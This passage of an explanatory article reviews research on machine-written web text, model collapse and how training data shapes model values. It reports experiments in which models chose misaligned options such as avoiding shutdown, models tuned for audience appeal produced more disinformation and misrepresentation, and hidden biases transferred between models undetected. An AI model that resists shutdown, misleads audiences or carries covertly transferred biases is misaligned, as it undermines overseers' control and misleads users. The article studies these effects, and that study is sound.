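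In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30 percent. The best share of synthetic textbooks was often below 5 percent in small experiments and rose with scale. Kang and colleagues conclude that the results for rephrased text contradict the claim that any synthetic data must make a model worse, while the textbook results partly match the predictions of collapse. When extrapolated to unlimited data and model size, their fitted curves give almost every mixture a lower loss than web text alone, but this is far beyond the scale of the models they trained.

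The web text was unfiltered, which gave the synthetic text an advantage in the comparison. Rephrasing a messy page also cleans it up, so filtering alone might have produced part of the gain. But the test text came mostly from collections compiled before ChatGPT, so the models could not improve their scores merely by predicting chatbot prose.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) uses stronger web text for comparison. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM, the filtered web corpus described in the previous section, scored 13.8. Every mixture they tested, with 10 to 90 percent rephrased text, scored higher than DCLM, and those with 60 to 80 percent scored highest, at around 16.8. Mixing in original web text improved the results for all four formats tested. For tutorials, the score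 rose from 12.3 with only synthetic text to 14.3 with an equal mixture.

The optimum is higher than Kang and colleagues' 30 percent partly because of the choice of measure. Text formatted as tables or questions and answers prepares a model for benchmark questions, whereas test loss measures how well it predicts ordinary prose. Models trained on the structured formats did much better at finding answers in a passage, but worse on two tests of everyday common sense. Web text restored some of their common-sense ability.

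Both studies cover a single round of training, so their results don't rule out damage that builds up over generations. The results also depend on what developers choose to generate. A web page written by a person and polished by a model is similar to Kang and colleagues' rephrased text. An article that a content farm generates from a keyword is more like their textbooks, but made with less care. This second kind of text is less useful for training and cheaper to mass-produce.

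### Which assumptions hold for the web

Accumulation describes the web better than replacement does. Schaeffer and colleagues add that training sets have grown from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and that data quality has improved. They don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit, but they do expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much. Two of the paper's four authors, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent. Penedo and colleagues' small-scale test of newer web crawls is broadly consistent with this forecast.

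Older human-written pages can't protect against model collapse on subjects that appeared after they were written. Suppose a new kettle goes on sale in 2027. If people write one of the first ten articles about it and models write the other nine, the human share for that subject is 10 percent, whatever the share on the web as a whole. A later model may therefore learn about the new kettle mostly from nine versions of the manufacturer's description, even if it has many human accounts of older kettles.

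Accumulation also requires developers to keep using the old text. When a developer trains on a sample of a growing pool, each old page appears in training less often. Using only recent crawls is closer to the replacement scenario. In both cases, new human writing partly compensates for the reduced use of old text, but neither the replacement nor the accumulation experiments account for this.

Human editors can reduce the systematic error by testing the method an article describes and correcting the text, which adds information that the model did not have. If they only remove awkward phrases, they may leave the facts unchanged and make the text harder for a filter to recognise as machine-written. The size of either effect is unknown because none of these experiments used machine-written web pages that people had edited and published in the ordinary way.

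### Does ranking protect variety?

Search engines, feeds and quality filters also select among texts, and the Gaussian example illustrates how strongly selection can reduce variety. If a filter removes the 10 percent of texts farthest from the mean, the remaining texts have only 62 percent of the original variance. At n = 100, sampling error would take about 47 generations to reduce the variance by the same amount. The filter would have the same immediate effect on a corpus written entirely by people, so a preference for typical text can reduce variety even without machine-written text.

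Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* that selection for usefulness can have the opposite effect. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model but learned from 50,000 new passages written by the previous one. They compared keeping all passages, keeping a random 70 percent, and keeping the best 70 percent. To find the best passages, a larger model judged whether a reader could extract answers from them, whether their statements were consistent, and whether they could be summarised faithfully.

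The researchers measured how regularly sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures, with higher scores meaning more regular language. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It followed a similar path when they started with artificially regular text, so noise removal alone does not explain the early rise. Only the quality filter, not a random one, sustained the score, so the benefit came from which passages it kept.

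This supports the idea that selecting good text can slow some forms of collapse, but it doesn't show that a search engine would have the same effect. The filter tested whether a passage communicated something, while a ranking system also rewards links, clicks and familiar wording. Regular sentence structure also doesn't imply a wide range of subjects or opinions. In the same experiments, rare forms disappeared first and irregular word forms became more regular, which can make language both tidier and less varied.

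Results from synthetic pretraining data suggest that rewarding consistent formatting is risky. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, researchers had two models turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions. Qwen 3 followed the required format every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68 percent of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text learned more. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3 began with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. The researchers call this template collapse. The two generators also differed in other ways, but across a wider set of models, more consistent formatting was associated with slightly worse results.

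A system that scored those outputs one at a time for completeness would probably have chosen Qwen 3's, and a ranking system that judges web pages separately has the same weakness. In the economic models, articles on neglected subjects attract more readers each, so a ranking system that responds to readership would help their authors, which could offset this weakness.

We don't know which effect is stronger on the real web. Google's first results contain relatively few machine-written articles, which may favour human variety, but retrieval models trained on relevance labels tend to favour general, self-contained summaries. A direct test would compare the pages a search engine ranks highly with an equally large random sample on the same subjects, counting the distinct facts, methods and viewpoints in each group. Counting the machine-written pages in each group would not be enough, because human-written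 pages can also repeat one another.

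## Training experiments on the values models absorb

A training corpus can stay varied and still give a model bad habits. Researchers can't read a model's values directly from its parameters, so they measure tendencies in its answers: how cheerful the tone is, how often it makes false claims, which political side it favours, whether it flatters or deceives people, and what it chooses when a question describes it as an AI that could gain from misbehaving. A model that predicts human text well can still score badly on any of these measures.

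### The tone of machine-written pages

In monthly samples of new web pages, Dolezal and colleagues found an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70 for AI-generated or AI-assisted pages and 0.34 for the rest. If those averages held for the whole web, a corpus with 24 percent AI-generated or AI-assisted pages would score about 0.43, a quarter higher than one written entirely by people. Part of the difference may come from subject matter, since sites dominated by machine-written text are more often businesses selling something.

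The AI pages were also 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning, with an average cosine similarity of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other pages. Cosine similarity is 1 for two texts whose vectors point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts, so two random pages of either kind still had little in common.

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant correlation between a month's level of AI text and its rate of false statements (−0.19) or the similarity of its writing styles (0.24), although most Americans they surveyed expected both to get worse. With fewer than three years of monthly samples, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest change. The results give no reason to expect that machine-written pages will make models less truthful, but some reason to expect a more positive tone.

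### How selection acts as training

Readers, publishers and platforms favour some texts over others, and a model trained on the favoured texts moves towards the qualities that got them chosen. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this effect mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their example, an image generator offers four pictures, the user keeps one, and the kept pictures become the training data for the next generator.

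Let r(x) be the reward of an item x, meaning how much people like it. Someone who sees K candidates picks each with a probability proportional to w(x) = e^r(x), which is always positive. If K is very large and the next model learns the chosen items perfectly, then

new share of x = old share of x × w(x) ÷ average w

The new average of w is therefore the old average of w² divided by the old average of w. Since the average of w² equals the variance plus the square of the average,

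new average w = old average w + variance of w ÷ old average w

A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls. It stops rising only when every remaining item has the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any K of at least 2, with slower progress when people choose among fewer candidates.

Suppose 10 percent of articles about kettles are alarming ("Is your kettle poisoning you?"), and readers are twice as likely to pick an alarming article as a plain one. One round of selection raises the alarming share to 18 percent, five rounds raise it to 78 percent, and ten raise it to 99 percent. If readers choose between two articles at a time, the first round raises the alarming share to 13 percent.

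After t rounds, each item's share is proportional to its original share times w^t. The same formula describes the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that raises a model's score on human preferences while penalising it for moving away from the original model. Each additional round of selection has the same effect as weakening that penalty. Web publishers could therefore end up tuning a model toward a goal that no developer chose.

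Selection can leave more than one kind of text. If calm and funny articles were equally popular, and more popular than any others, both would survive in their original ratio. How much variety is lost depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between items.

Human text limits the effect. Suppose each generation trains on a mixture of 76 percent human-written articles, a tenth of which are alarming, and 24 percent selected machine output. The alarming share then settles at 13 percent. It settles at 25 percent if half the mixture is machine output, and at 82 percent if 90 percent is. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model can drift from the human data, but when 24 percent of the mixture is machine-written, the proof covers only choices among at most four candidates.

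These figures assume that nobody selects the human text. If the same readers also reward human writers for alarming articles, and the alarming share of human articles rises from a tenth to a fifth, the alarming share of the 76/24 mixture settles at 25 percent instead of 13. At today's machine-written share, the effect of incentives on human writers could matter more than the feedback loop between models.

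### When the reward is engagement

The proof does not require the reward to measure quality. If r stands for clicks or watching time, selection raises that measure, including any part that comes from fear or flattery. Side effects can also appear when the reward seems neutral. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues trained a generator on pictures of ten kinds of object and kept the generated pictures that a classifier recognised most confidently. The selection rule was not based on the kind of object, yet the mix of kinds grew more uneven over ten rounds. When they mixed real pictures back in, the mix stayed roughly even and the reward still rose.

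All of these experiments used simple shapes or images. A later paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), includes a test with GPT-2 on news text and drops the assumption that tastes stay fixed. In its model, people gradually come to prefer what they are shown. Without outside data, an item with a large enough early advantage takes over completely, even if different initial tastes would have led to another item taking over.

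With enough outside data, the starting point no longer affects the outcome. But the proof uses very conservative constants, so if people are moderately selective between items (τ = 1 in the paper), it guarantees this only when selected machine output makes up less than about 1 percent of the training data. The result may hold at much higher shares, but the proof doesn't cover them. Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from users who chose items to mislead it.

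Selection has to work less directly on the web than in these models, because crawlers also collect articles that nobody has read. It works through publishers who write more of what pays, links that popular pages attract, and quality filters trained on popular text.

### Models trained on popular posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from popular Twitter posts. They built two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a public collection of posts from 2021 to 2023. The "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. They trained four existing chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on one set or the other, and then on 5,000 general examples of instructions and answers.

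The table gives results for the largest model, Llama 3 8B, on scales from 0 to 100. The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations.

| Measure | Before | After long, ignored posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of following harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
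| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy on hard science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |

About half of the rise in psychopathy also occurred in the control model (middle column), which had trained on posts nobody liked, so any Twitter text, or any further training, may produce that half. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk in the training data. It was 39 with 20 percent junk, 29 with 50 percent and 74 with 80 percent.

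Xing and colleagues then selected posts by popularity alone and by length alone. AdvBench risk was 6.4 points higher after training on popular posts than on ignored ones, and 28.6 points higher after training on short posts than on long ones. Popularity did more damage to reasoning than brevity did, with gaps of 16.6 and 10.0 points. For safety, then, brevity explains much more of the result than popularity does. A feed could still cause the safety harm by rewarding short posts, but a search engine that favours long guides would not.

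The posts also date mostly from before ChatGPT, so the experiment tests what people reward and not what machines write.

### Models tuned to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the earlier step, in which competition for an audience changes what a model writes. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, another model simulated 20 people with different backgrounds comparing two messages. They then trained the writing model on the message the majority preferred. This is one round of Ferbach and colleagues' selection with two candidates. In a second version, they also trained the writing model to predict the audience's comments.

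The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after the second kind of training.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
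| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, though its posts also became more popular with the simulated audience. In sales, the simpler training method raised Qwen's misrepresentation from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024 and hardly increased its win rate. Nine of the ten combinations got worse despite instructions to stay truthful, so the overall trend is believable, but most of the changes are small.

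In one test, the simulated audience's preferences carried over to people. When shown pairs of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent).

A content farm could run the same procedure with real click data, and its articles could enter a later training corpus. El and Zou did not train a second model on the winning messages, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a model would acquire the same tendencies.

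### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Text can also carry a trait that no reader would notice. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers then names the cat as its favourite animal more often. Related traits can spread too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour often raised the student's preference for similar colours.

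Subliminal learning seems to need conditions that are rare on the web. If any text from a biased model could cause it, filtering by content would not protect a corpus. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists from a copy of the model biased toward wolves. They used LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original model fixed and training a small add-on. With the most effective add-on size, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. The share was only 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

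Subliminal learning generally also requires that teacher and student start from the same model. Pretraining on web text starts from random parameters, adjusts all of them and draws on the output of many unrelated models, so hidden signals of this kind are unlikely to be a major way that web pages shape a model's values. This conclusion is uncertain partly because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, which they trained through a service that doesn't disclose its method.

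Biases in ordinary prose pass between models more easily. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a simple set of concise answers transferred a bias from one model family to another, and none of their defences could reliably detect it. The words that revealed a bias also differed between teacher models, which makes it hard to search for a bias without knowing which model wrote the text.

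### Stories about AI

Models may learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One received ordinary web text from DCLM, the filtered corpus described earlier. For another, the researchers removed text about AI, which took out about 9 percent of the data. The last two received the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

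The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and counted how often it picked the misaligned one. There were two sets of questions, and the extra documents covered the scenarios in only the first.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
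| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and their effect extended to new scenarios. The bad examples added six points on the first set of scenarios and nothing on the new ones. A large increase in frightening AI stories written to attract clicks might therefore change models less than one would fear, perhaps because the web already contains so many.

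The researchers still got most of the benefit when they added the good examples only in the last tenth of training. The high-scoring pages that developers often save for the end of training may therefore have an outsized influence on a model's behaviour.

The experiment had only one training run per condition and used models far less capable than frontier models. It tested them on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The researchers also wrote about 2,800 good documents for each covered question, a concentration that no web crawl would contain by accident.

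### Values from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added text expressing the desired character to the training corpus. They selected about 10 percent of documents, including all those a classifier rated as harmful, and had a model insert a first-person reaction into each. The model followed a constitution, a written list of principles. Its comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training text.

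At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, models that saw the comments from the beginning followed the constitution better and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Models that saw the same comments only near the end showed no improvement on the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment to 19 in the larger one.

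This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found that late examples worked nearly as well, but the two studies used different material and tests. Tice and colleagues' stories show an AI making the kind of decision they tested, which a model may be able to learn late in training. Minder and colleagues' comments are mostly reactions to unrelated documents, so a model has to generalise much further. Late comments were enough to make models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety rules.

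The form of the text also matters. In the smaller version, training on comments written in the third person made the model follow its constitution only slightly better than ordinary training did. Most machine-written web pages are not first-person reflections by an AI, so they may shape a model's values less efficiently than these experiments suggest.

### State media in training data

Some incentives to fill the web with text don't depend on readers. Governments, for example, fund state media outlets that publish in bulk, in many languages, and usually charge nothing. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion and found 118 million articles from these outlets. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control, rather than independent public broadcasters such as the BBC,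 rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

That increase is smaller than it sounds, because state media of both kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of the total. The last jump, after mid-2024, came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers, which changed the mix of the remaining corpus even though controlled outlets hardly wrote more.

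The problem is greater in languages with little text online. State outlets supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages. More than half of those, or roughly one Uyghur page in ten, come from outlets whose editorial line is controlled by a government.

Such text can change models' answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models about China's institutions and leaders, and got more positive answers in Chinese than in English. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the work, the researchers also found Chinese state-coordinated media in training corpora, and further pretraining on that material made models' answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Across countries, models' answers were more pro-government in the languages of places with less media freedom, a result Waight, Yang and colleagues describe as correlational.

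Together, the training experiment and the audits are the most complete evidence available of how an incentive can affect a model. The experiment shows that state media text can have the effect, and the audits show the expected pattern in products people use. It is unclear how much of that pattern comes from state media, since ordinary writers in a country without press freedom may also avoid criticising the government.

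Some developers already filter training data by source and topic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that blocks known sources of disinformation and removes Russian-language pages on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. Agreement among pages on such topics is weak evidence of what people think.

### Does post-training override pretraining?

One might expect post-training to erase whatever web text taught, since most of its data comes from sources other than the open web.

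When Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. They suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. Minder and colleagues found that their models did better in moral dilemmas only when the post-training examples were written in the same character as the comments. A developer who post-trains for a different character might lose most of what the corpus taught, good or bad.

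Other results show that differences can survive post-training. Tice and colleagues tested post-trained models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one given good examples. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 percent. Raising the share improved resistance to jailbreaks but hardly affected choices in the dilemmas, where the models that had seen the comments from the start continued to do better.

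The two kinds of behaviour also responded differently to later training. After Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. The models' values weakened too, but the models that had seen the comments from the start kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what was lost.

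Xing and colleagues tried to undo the effects of junk posts by training the model on up to 50,000 general instruction examples, 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Its AdvBench risk stayed 17 points above the original model's. This is weaker evidence that the effects persist than it appears, because a developer would repair the model with data designed to teach safety, not general instructions.

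None of these studies used the long reinforcement learning that leading laboratories now apply, which could remove much more of the values absorbed in pretraining. However, the audits of commercial models still found the difference between Chinese and English answers after the developers' full post-training. Post-training probably works best on the problems developers test for. They can easily test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but they can easily overlook a slightly more favorable view of a government, a product or a reader's own ideas.

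### Good habits from machine-written text

Machine-written text could also improve the next generation of models. Chatbots are usually polite and often recommend caution, so a corpus with more of their prose might contain less abuse than one written entirely by people. In Tice and colleagues' study, machine-written documents cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. Minder and colleagues' comments were also machine-written.

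However, the same group of models wrote Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI, because the researchers asked for them. What a model learns from a text depends on who requested the text as well as on which model wrote it. The operators of the AutoBait network told a model to provoke fear and anger, and a well-behaved model's usual politeness would hardly show in the resulting slides. On the web, such requests often come from publishers who are paid by the page view.

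The experiments also used synthetic data created deliberately, with a clear moral subject. An ordinary machine-written page about kettles or plumbing contains few decisions to imitate. A model trained on such pages may pick up their tone more readily than any values in them, and a cheerful tone has a drawback if it teaches the model to praise a bad plan. Nobody seems to have tested whether the positivity that Dolezal and colleagues measured makes later models more likely to flatter users.

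### The experiment that nobody has run

Each of these studies covers part of the path from incentives to values. El and Zou trained models on the messages that a simulated audience preferred, but they did not train a second model on those models' output. Xing and colleagues trained models on popular posts but did not vary the platform's rules. No published experiment appears to vary a ranking or payment rule, collect the text that writers produce under each version, and measure the values of models trained on it.

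Existing methods could be combined to test whether the way writers are paid affects the values that models absorb from their text. Researchers could have the same group of writing models produce articles for a simulated audience under two rules, one that pays per view and one that pays only when readers later rate the advice as correct. They would take equal amounts of text on the same subjects from each set of articles, apply the same quality filter, train several models on each set and give them identical post-training. A third group of models, trained on unselected articles, would show how much of any change came from the writing models themselves. Comparing the trained models only with the model before training would not be enough, as Xing and colleagues' control group shows.

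The cost is manageable. Training each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. At a hypothetical $2 an hour, three full runs for each of the three groups would cost about $360,000, and adding the articles only near the end of training would cost far less. Making the simulated audience realistic is harder. These readers don't get bored, don't remember which site misled them and don't stop visiting, and those reactions determine what a payment rule rewards in the long run. A platform that already tests ranking changes on random groups of creators could avoid this problem by comparing what those groups write.
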